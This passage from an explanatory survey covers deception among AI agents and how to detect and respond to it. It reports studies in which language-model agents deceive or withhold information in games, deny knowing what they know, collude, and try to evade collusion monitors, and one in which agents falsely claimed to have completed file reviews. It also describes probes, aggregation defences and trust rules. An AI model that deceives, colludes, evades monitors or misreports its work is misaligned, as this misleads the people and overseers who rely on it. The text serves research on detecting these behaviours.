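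The votes also reveal some players' roles. Under the published rule for generating them, an Evil player never votes against a team that includes the other Evil player. Every failed team includes an Evil player, so anyone who voted against a team that then failed must be Good. A model could learn this from the training games, but human players don't follow this rule.

The detector's training prompts also differed from its test prompts. In training, each prompt included the reference records from the previous two rounds, which often revealed the answer. Copying the suspects from the previous reference record would have solved 18 of the 25 test games. In the test, the detector had only its own earlier records, so a mistake in the first round could carry through to the last.

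Saad and colleagues also tested the detectors on 20 six-player games played by people, with some special roles. Training raised F1 over all rounds from 0.43–0.46 to 0.53–0.60 but did not reliably improve the final verdicts. The untrained model identified the right pair in 40% or 20% of games, depending on the prompt, and the trained versions did so in 20% to 47%. The detector that had solved 18 of the 25 artificial games solved seven of the 20 human ones.

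Even the improvement in F1 is smaller than it looks, because it came mainly from naming more suspects. Accusing all five candidates gives an F1 of 0.57, almost the same as the best detector's 0.58. But that detector named only 2.4 players per round and was right about 53% of them, compared with 40% for random accusations, so it had learned a little about human deception.

Saad and colleagues note that generated dialogue may lack the hesitations, emotion and changes of topic found in human deception. They suggest having people write new utterances for the same tactics. That would make the wording more realistic, but the tactics would still be linked to roles.

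### Vague statements and outright lies

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) examines what deceivers say in 1,100 text-based games of Among Us. In the game, "impostors" secretly kill crew members and then join the meetings where the group decides whom to eject. Every player ran on Llama 3.2, which Meta released in 2024. Another language model, Gemini, sorted the deceptive statements into three types.

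| Type | Share of deceptive statements |
|---|---|
| Equivocation: vague or noncommittal language | 91.2% |
| Falsification: a false claim | 2.2% |
| Concealment: leaving out relevant facts | 0.7% |
| Missing or unusable text | 6.0% |

None of the three types reliably predicted who won. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. Part of the reason may be that such games have more meetings, and so more talk of every kind.

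The 91% probably overstates how often these agents equivocated in order to deceive. The published scheme has no category for honest statements, so ordinary vagueness may have been counted as equivocation. Telling vagueness from lying also requires facts that aren't in the statement itself. One of the paper's examples of equivocation is "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened," which is a lie if the speaker is the killer. Two people who coded a sample of 50 statements agreed on 73% of them.

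Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) tried to label each statement more directly in *WOLF*, a version of Werewolf with eight players. After every public statement, the speaker privately reports whether it was deceptive, and the other players judge whether it was. Across 100 games, Agarwal and colleagues report that werewolves deceived in 31% of their turns. When the other players called a statement deceptive, they were right 72% of the time, but they caught only 48% of the deceptive statements, and their overall accuracy was 52%.

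These rates are hard to rely on. In the paper's breakdown by role, werewolves labelled 56 of their 74 statements deceptive (76%, not 31%). Villagers, who have little reason to lie, labelled 71% of theirs deceptive. The speakers seem to have counted hedging and caution as deception. In the published counts of observers' judgements, about 72% of the statements were labelled deceptive, so an observer that called every statement deceptive would have been right more often than the actual observers.

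A better measure here is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen deceptive case higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The observers' suspicion scores reached only 0.55 to 0.58. Observers did better at identifying roles over time, as average suspicion of werewolves rose from 52% to 62% during a game while suspicion of villagers stayed flat.

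LieCraft, a 2026 game by Olson and colleagues, also has hidden roles but lets agents choose whether to defect. Saad and colleagues cite it as evidence that leading models deceive other agents when doing so serves an objective.

### Deception that nobody assigned

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) gives no agent a deceptive role. Four agents each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth most to an agent that has a room to itself, and the fourth is a "death room", where an agent loses a point. One agent learns which room is the death room, and the others don't know that anyone has been told. The informed agent can get the best score either by keeping quiet or by warning the others and agreeing with them who goes where.

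The informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of 392 games across eight leading models. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. This count includes agents that only kept quiet, which is withholding and not always deception. In 69% of its games, Grok 4.6 either stayed silent or endorsed a plan that put another agent in the death room. The two Claude models more often proposed that another agent take the death room, which implies that the room is safe. Only one of the 392 games fell into the category for false statements about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge, so a detector that looked only for false statements would have missed almost all of this behaviour.

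Casey and colleagues then told all four agents that one of them knew the death room, without saying which. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, including from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the number of games with false statements rose from one to 42, and in 39 of these the informed agent denied having the information. Direct questions seem to have led some agents to lie instead of staying silent, which at least gives a detector a claim to check.

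The uninformed agents were poor judges of honesty. When the informed agent had given an honest warning, agents that voiced doubts about it entered the death room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for the rest. At least one agent entered in 88% of the honest games when the agents had no reason to think that anyone knew where the danger was. That share fell to 0.4% once every agent knew that somebody was informed.

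### Reading the network's internal state

A detector with access to a language model's internals can use its activations instead of relying on its messages. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, on activations from known cases, such as honest and deceptive answers. The probe then scores new activations by how closely they resemble the deceptive ones.

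Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues showed in 2025 that probes on a single model can catch lies with few false alarms, but the probes also reacted to honest text about deception. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* extends the method to groups. It trains a probe on committee discussions in which some agents have secret instructions to collude, then scores every agent in a new group and combines the scores. One way to combine them is to take the highest score in the group. Another uses the gap between the two highest scores and the rest, which suits collusion between two agents.

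The hardest test was a blackjack game in which one agent counted cards and passed the count to a partner in ordinary-looking table talk. Even when given examples of collusion, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 colluding groups from the transcripts. Probes trained only on the committees separated colluding from honest groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 for the best method on each of four open models. But no single rule for combining scores was best everywhere, so an operator choosing a rule beforehand might do worse. The probes transferred only partly to agents that had started colluding without instructions.

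### Told to collude or choosing to collude

In the committee training data, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could score perfectly by recognising the instruction. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tests this possibility by adding refusers, agents that receive the same instruction to collude but decline it. Its committees have three to eight agents, which discuss a case for four rounds and then vote between a fair option and the one the colluders want.

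The published type of probe did no better than chance at telling colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Another published detector, designed to find agents with abnormal activations, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. Mohsin and Rahman then trained two better probes. They trained one on agents instructed to collude, with refusers and several kinds of honest agents as counterexamples, and the other on agents that all had the same prompt and could choose whether to collude.

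| Test | Probe trained on instructed agents | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers (AUROC) | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the instruction removed from the text | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Collusion attempts caught, with 1% false alarms | 86% | 19%, or 45% with more honest examples |

The first probe performs very well only when the text the model reads includes the instruction to collude, because most of its success came from recognising that instruction. The second probe detects something about the agent's own choice, which is closer to the intention that the causal definition of deception requires, but it is still a weak detector. If one group in a hundred colluded, and a detector caught 45% of the colluding groups and falsely flagged 1% of the others, about two-thirds of the groups it flagged would not have colluded.

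A probe that recognises instructions can still be useful when the operator cannot see them, for example after an attacker has inserted one into an agent's input. It may also detect goals that never appear in a prompt. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned some agents on colluders' replies so that they pursued the goal without an instruction. The first probe separated these agents from agents fine-tuned on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995, but at its original threshold it flagged 21% of the groups with no colluders. The second probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding groups.

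Two more of their checks apply to any detector. After the vote, a rule that flags votes for the colluders' option reaches an AUROC of 0.99, so a test that includes the outcome shows little about whether a detector can detect deception. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argues for that option in public before the vote. Their best reader of the agents' public positions catches 5% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. Much of the probes' advantage over such readers comes from access to instructions that aren't in the public discussion.

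A probe trained on committees transferred better than expected to software code review, where it ranked cases with an AUROC of 0.994, although its false alarm rate rose from 1% to 2.5%. But on another team's recordings of agents that colluded openly and without instructions, the probe did no better than guessing, while a simple word-counting classifier reached an AUROC of 0.89. The share of collusion attempts caught also fell, from 87% to 55%, when the agents knew about the monitor and the colluders were instructed to evade it, though resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. All of these methods need the activations of every agent, so a buyer cannot use them when the seller runs on someone else's closed model.

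### From games to agents at work

An Avalon detector can rely on there being exactly two Evil players, and a failed quest proves that somebody on the team sabotaged it. A workplace detector would have neither advantage, because there may be no deceiver among the agents and a successful deception produces no such evidence. None of the AVCORP games has an entirely honest group, so the results don't measure how often the detector would accuse somebody in such a group.

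Framing a task as a game also implies that deception is allowed. The prompt in Four Bridges includes an instruction to maximise the score and describes the informed agent's knowledge as secret. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that a model may take deception less seriously in a game than in real use, but they expect the tendencies to carry over because deployed agents often have goals and private information too. It is plausible that deployed agents would also tend to deceive, but not that they would do so at the same rate. One added sentence reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's deception rate from 90% to 0%, and a different task could change the behaviour just as much.

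Studies of agents doing ordinary work give better evidence about deception at work than studies that involve opponents or hidden roles. Casey and colleagues cite one such study, published by Smyth and colleagues in 2026, in which agents had to review a set of files. In most runs the agents skipped some files, and in most of those runs they falsely claimed a complete review or concealed the gap. Checking a log of the files the agent opened would expose the false report without any theory of the agent's mind, but it would not show whether the agent had hidden the gap or lost track of it.

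## Responding to suspected deception

A buyer that doubts the seller's report of "No accidents" can accept it anyway, suspend judgement, or check it with an independent source such as the registry. It can also give less weight to the seller's later reports, stop dealing with the seller, or punish it, for example with a bad public rating. The buyer can combine these responses, which have different effects on the information it has stored.

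| Response | The report | Conclusions already drawn from it | The seller's later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | The buyer believes it | The buyer keeps them | Count as before |
| Suspend judgement | The buyer records only that the seller said it | The buyer drops those without other support | Count as before |
| Check | The buyer suspends judgement until the result arrives | The buyer restores them or drops them for good | Count for more or less, depending on the result |
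| Discount the seller | Becomes less probable | Become less probable | Count for less |
| Cut the seller off | Stays on record but supports nothing | The buyer drops those without other support | Never arrive |
| Punish | No change | No change | May become more truthful |

The distrustful BMW buyer made the mistake of believing the opposite of a suspect claim instead of suspending judgement about it. The receiver that rejected every offer after an anomaly in effect cut off the sender.

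### Repairing beliefs

Suppose the buyer accepted "No accidents", inferred that the frame was straight and the price fair, and decided to buy. A mechanic who inspected the car also said the frame was straight. If the registry then shows a crash, the buyer should drop "no accidents", "the price is fair" and its intention to buy. It can keep "the frame is straight", because the mechanic's inspection still supports it.

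To remove beliefs that depend on a lie, the program has to store the reasons for each belief as well as who supplied it. If it stores "the price is fair" as its own conclusion, with no link to the seller's message, it will keep that belief after detecting the lie.

A belief network that keeps the message as evidence needs no separate repair step. In the used-car network, "No accidents" lowered the probability of a crash from 0.10 to 0.017. If the buyer later learns that this seller says "No accidents" about every car, recalculating returns the probability to 0.10 and corrects everything that depends on it. A program that had kept only the figure 0.017 could not make this correction.

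The buyer should decide what else to reconsider based on why the report was false. An honest error casts doubt mainly on other claims from the same faulty records, while a lie casts doubt on everything the seller said to promote the sale. A lie casts less doubt on statements against the seller's interest, such as an admission that the tyres are worn.

A false report can affect more than the buyer's own beliefs. If the buyer has told another buyer that the car never crashed, it needs a record of whom it told so that it can send a correction. The second buyer also needs to know that the claim came from the seller, or it may count the seller's report and the first buyer's report as independent evidence.

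### When to check

Let p be the probability that a report is true. Suppose that acting on a false report costs 10, ignoring a true one costs 4, and a check costs 1 and always gives the right answer. The expected costs are then

$$\text{act} = 10(1-p), \qquad \text{ignore} = 4p, \qquad \text{check} = 1.$$

Checking is cheaper than acting when 1 < 10(1 − p), which means p < 0.9. It is cheaper than ignoring the report when 1 < 4p, which means p > 0.25. The buyer should therefore check when p lies between 0.25 and 0.9, act on the report above that range and ignore it below. For any costs L for acting on a false report, M for ignoring a true one and c for checking, the range is

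$$\frac{c}{M} < p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

If no check is available, the buyer should act when 10(1 − p) < 4p, or when p is above about 0.71. At that threshold, acting and not acting each cost about 2.86 on average. The better choice never has a higher average cost than this, so a check that costs more than 2.86 is never worth buying.

With these costs, the buyer that estimated a 0.017 chance of a crash should accept "No accidents" without checking. The BMW buyer, whose trust was 0.4, should have paid for an inspection.

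In the rule, the cost of a false alarm is the 4 that the buyer loses by disbelieving a true report from an honest seller. If the seller also takes offence and leaves, and its future business is worth another 6, the cost rises to 10 and the lower bound falls to 0.1. The buyer should then check many reports that it would otherwise dismiss.

The check can also raise a false alarm. Suppose the registry confuses similar number plates and contradicts one true report in ten. Checking then costs 1 + 0.4p, and the range shrinks to between 0.28 and 0.87. If the registry also misses one false report in ten, the range is 0.43 to 0.85.

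The decision to punish should depend on the probability that the sender is dishonest, not the probability that the report is false, because a report can be false without being a lie. In the used-car network, if the registry contradicts a seller's report of "No accidents", the probability that the seller is dishonest is 0.69. Suppose that punishing an honest seller does three times as much harm as letting a dishonest one go. The buyer should then punish only if the probability of dishonesty exceeds 0.75, so it should not yet punish this seller, although it should reject the report.

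### Updating trust

A simple way to learn how far to trust a seller is to count its reports that turned out true, t, and those that turned out false, f:

$$\text{trust} = \frac{t+1}{t+f+2}$$

A new seller starts with a trust of 0.5, and one with 18 true reports has a trust of 0.95. If the second seller's next report proves false, its trust falls only to 0.905. A buyer that used this number as p in the rule above would still accept the seller's following report without checking it.

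The buyer can make a proven lie count for more than an honest error. If a lie counts as five false reports, the same seller's trust score drops to 0.76 and takes 36 more true reports to rise above 0.9 again. The weight should reflect the probability that the report was a lie, since a heavy penalty for every false report would drive out honest sellers with poor records. The buyer should also count only reports it has found to be true or false. If it counted every report it accepted, its trust in a successful liar would keep rising.

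Remembering past conduct seems to help language-model agents too. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a game in which such agents share a biosphere and can attack one another. Giving the agents a memory of reputations raised the share of the biosphere that survived from 40% to 54% without deception enabled and from 46% to 61% with it, but barely changed the number of attacks. Perhaps unexpectedly, more of the biosphere survived when the rules enabled deception, whether or not the agents had the memory.

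### Honest agents that distrust one another

In 2003, *Towards deception in agents* presented a test-bed in which agents with beliefs, desires and intentions work together and may deceive one another. The agents range from benevolent to selfish and vary in trustworthiness. They also differ in how they respond to being deceived, from mood swings to hardly any reaction. The experiments varied trustworthiness and measured how well the group performed.

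Ward and Hexmoor give figures from a simulator of this kind in *Deception as a Means for Power among Collaborative Agents*. Five agents push blocks around a 12-by-12 board to level the ground, because an agent owns the areas it levels and can collect solar energy there. They send each other descriptions of the terrain. An agent with a trustworthiness of 1.0 never lies on purpose, while one at 0.1 lies often and blatantly. Before sending a lie, a deceiver simulates how the receiver would react. Each experiment had 20 trials of 1,000 steps.

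When two agents at 0.1 played with three honest ones, the deceivers gained land at the honest agents' expense. The honest agents came to distrust them, but only after the deceivers had profited from being trusted. When all five agents were at 0.1, they interfered with one another's plans and the group performed worst of all. Discounting a liar after the deception therefore gave only partial protection.

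Receivers also mistook some honest agents for deceivers. An agent might truthfully report a block, but if a third agent moved it before the receiver could look, the receiver would take the report for a lie. In one set of experiments, receivers distrusted agents in an entirely honest group 88% less often than deceivers, or about an eighth as often. In another, they distrusted deceivers 169% more often than agents in the honest group, which means they distrusted the honest agents over a third as often as the deceivers. A receiver could avoid many of these mistakes by recording when the sender saw the terrain and lowering its trust only if the report was false at that time.

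Deceivers did much worse when they did not know the others' strategies. Their messages did 66% less harm to other agents' plans, and the three honest agents gained 28% more land than in an all-honest group. Ward and Hexmoor explain that honest agents still benefited from the deceivers' truthful messages, which would be a reason to discount a liar instead of cutting it off. But this can't fully explain the gain, because in the all-honest group every agent tried to send the truth.

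### Language models that pool their answers

Designers also combine several language models so that each can improve on the others' answers. In the "Mixture of Agents" design, three models answer a question, three more read those answers and write their own, and a final model, the aggregator, combines the second set. The design relies on the sincerity assumption. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tested that assumption by making one model deceptive.

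A judge model compared the group's answers to 805 general questions with those of a version of GPT-4. The honest group had a length-corrected win rate of 49.2%, compared with 38.1% for its aggregator alone. When Wolf and colleagues told one model in the second layer to argue for the opposite conclusion and allowed it to invent evidence, the group's win rate fell to 37.9%. One deceiver in a group of seven therefore cancelled the whole benefit of pooling answers.

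The second task used hard multiple-choice questions about a long passage. Each adviser saw only part of the passage and the aggregator saw none of it. A single deceiver, which argued for a wrong answer and against the right one, cut accuracy from 92% to 44%.

Wolf and colleagues tried four defences, partly inspired by the elections of the Doge of Venice, which alternated votes with random draws:

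- **Dropout & Vote** has the aggregator answer from different subsets of the second-layer answers, then takes the most common result.
- **Dropout & Cluster** also starts from subsets, but sorts the resulting answers into two groups by similarity of meaning. The aggregator then writes a final answer from the larger group.
- **Cluster & Filter** sorts the second-layer answers themselves into two groups and discards the smaller one.
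- **Cluster & Prompt** discards nothing, but tells the aggregator which group each answer belongs to.

| Defence against one deceiver | Accuracy on the passage | Win rate on general questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 37.9% |
| Dropout & Vote | 61% | Not applicable |
| Dropout & Cluster | 80% | 50.1% |
| Cluster & Filter | 82% | 50.2% |
| Cluster & Prompt | 55% | Not tested |
| No deceiver, no defence | 92% | 49.2% |

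Two of the defences recovered the full win rate and at least three-quarters of the lost accuracy on the passage. Dropout & Vote probably did worse because the deceiver's answer is in four of the seven non-empty subsets of three answers. The weak result for Cluster & Prompt suggests that warning a model about a suspect answer protects it much less than removing the answer.

These defences respond to disagreement, which does not prove that anyone lied. Cluster & Filter, applied to three answers, normally discards one of them even if all three are honest. This does little harm when the other two contain the same information, but more when only the discarded adviser saw the relevant page. If two of the three advisers deceive in similar ways, the filter will discard the honest one. Wolf and colleagues tested the defences only against a single deceiver that did not disguise its answer to resemble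 the others.

### Populations in which agents copy success

The responses described so far protect one agent or one group. Whether they also make deception rarer depends on who bears the burden of investigating and punishing it. *The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) studies this with a public goods game in which shared knowledge is the public good.

The population has 100 agents, and five at a time are picked to play. Contributors each pay 1 into a pool, which is tripled and divided equally among the participants, whether or not they paid. Defectors openly pay nothing. Deceivers also pay nothing but pretend to have paid, so ordinary punishers don't punish them. Loners stay out of the game and receive a small fixed income. Agents tend to copy strategies that earn more, and occasionally try one at random.

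Deceiving has a cost in the model:

$$\text{cost} = n(1-t)(1-k) + 0.8\,i\,(1-k)$$

Here n is the number of agents to convince, t the level of trust, k the deceiver's skill at communicating, and i the number of interrogators. Trust is the share of agents that are not open defectors, so deceivers count towards it. Interrogators contribute to the pool. They also give up some of their payoff to question others and punish the deceivers they find, and they never punish an honest agent by mistake.

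Punishers either contribute a fixed amount in advance, as if to fund a central police force ("pool" punishers), or give up some of their payoff for each defector they punish ("peer" punishers). Sarkadi and colleagues ran each combination 1,000 times, starting each run with a population of defectors.

| Who is available to enforce contributions | Contributors if agents always copy the better strategy | Contributors if copying is weaker |
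|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of punisher, no deceivers in the game | 99% | 99% |
| Both kinds of punisher, with deceivers | 20% | 19% |
| Pool punishers and separate interrogators | 19% | 19% |
| Peer punishers and separate interrogators | 20% | 20% |
| Agents that interrogate and also pool-punish | 13% | 14% |
| Agents that interrogate and also peer-punish | 77% | 28% |

Punishers and interrogators both count as contributors. When interrogators replaced peer punishers, deceivers fell from 29% to 21% of the population, but open defectors, who now faced only pool punishers, rose from 32% to 38%. Cooperation recovered only when the same agents dealt with both deceivers and open defectors, paid for each case as it arose, and others reliably copied them.

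Sarkadi and colleagues conclude that decentralised investigation can restore cooperation. This result is fragile, since cooperation fell from 77% to 28% when copying was weaker. Heavier punishment of deceivers reduced their numbers in every version with interrogators, but increased total cooperation only when the same agents handled both offences. In the centralised version, the penalty had to exceed 800, compared with its usual 0.8, before it helped. Highly skilled deceivers came to dominate even against the best enforcers, because the cost formula sets the cost of deception to zero at a skill of 1.

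Experiments with people also suggest that the threat of punishment may not be enough to prevent deception. *Punishing liars* (2018) reviews an earlier experiment in which receivers could reduce both players' earnings to zero. Receivers with this power trusted senders more, but senders did not tell them the truth significantly more often.

### Truth-tellers, investigators and deceivers

In *The Triangles of Dishonesty*, Sarkadi and Lewis (2024) used simpler games to model the evolution of lies, bullshit and deception. When agents cared about doing better than others, deception became evolutionarily stable, meaning that no rare alternative could displace it. It was not stable when agents cared only about their own payoffs.

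Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026), in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, extend one of these games to 900 agents in networks. Truth-tellers are honest and check nothing, while investigators are honest and pay 0.25 to verify what others say. A deceiver gains 0.5 from exploiting a truth-teller, minus the cost of deceiving, which is 0.4 in the main experiments. Payoffs are relative, so one agent's gain is the other's loss:

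- A deceiver beats a truth-teller by 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.10.
- An investigator beats a deceiver by 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15.
- A truth-teller beats an investigator by 0.25, because it saves the cost of checking.

As in rock-paper-scissors, no strategy wins permanently. Once investigators have driven out the deceivers, checking becomes wasted effort and truth-tellers spread, which gives deceivers new victims.

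Song and colleagues report that penalising exposed deceivers does not end these cycles. But the published payoff for a deceiver that meets an investigator is (1 − ε)(0.25 − 0.4), so raising the penalty ε from 0 to 0.8 shrinks the deceiver's loss from 0.15 to 0.03. The result is therefore little evidence about penalties that increase a deceiver's loss.

They then added artificial agents that never change strategy and measured what the remaining agents did. The table shows the strongest effect in each network.

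| Network | Share of deceivers with permanent truth-tellers | Share of truth-tellers with permanent investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with four neighbours each | 85%, when 13% are permanent | 66%, when 29% are permanent |
| Everyone connected | 70%, when 30% are permanent | 80%, when 20% are permanent |
| A few agents with many connections | 89%, when 2% are permanent | 74%, when 1% are permanent |

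Permanent truth-tellers made deception more common because they gave deceivers a steady supply of victims. Permanent investigators made honesty more common, partly by defeating deceivers and partly because truth-tellers could benefit without having to check others themselves. Beyond a certain number, adding more investigators weakened this effect. The investigators in this model never make mistakes, so the results do not show what would happen if they accused honest agents.

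### Exploiting a fixed rule

The permanent truth-tellers follow the simplest fixed rule and accept everything. More careful rules have weaknesses too. Under the checking rule above, a seller can lie in 9% of its reports without ever being checked. The buyer then loses an average of 0.9 per report, slightly less than the cost of checking each one.

The seller can do more damage by saving its lies for important occasions, as the senders in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment did. If acting on a particular false report would cost the buyer 100 instead of 10, the upper bound for checking rises from 0.9 to 0.99. A buyer that recalculates the bound for each decision will check that report, but one that keeps a single threshold will not.

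Random checks leave the seller with no report that it knows will go unchecked. Suppose the seller gains 5 from a successful lie and loses 45 if the buyer catches it. Lying is unprofitable on average once the buyer checks more than one report in ten, since at that rate the expected loss equals the expected gain (0.1 × 45 = 0.9 × 5). Checking one report in ten costs the buyer only about 0.1 per report. The checks must be unpredictable, because a seller that knew the buyer inspected every tenth car would lie about the other nine. The seller must also be unable to avoid the loss. If it can return under a new name and so loses only 5 when caught, the buyer has to check more than half of its reports.

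Rules that reward past cooperation can also give agents an incentive to deceive. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) uses a game-theoretic model to show that cheats can misrepresent their past actions or intentions to exploit agents that help only cooperators. Better detection may not solve this problem, since *Costly hide and seek pays* (2014) finds that a higher success rate in identifying defectors does not necessarily favour cooperation.

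Deceivers that work together can also turn the target's defences against an honest agent, as inspection programs B and C did to A. If two sellers contradict a third, the buyer can suspend judgement on the third seller's report, because that is easy to reverse. The buyer should get evidence from a source that none of the sellers controls before it cuts off or punishes the third seller.
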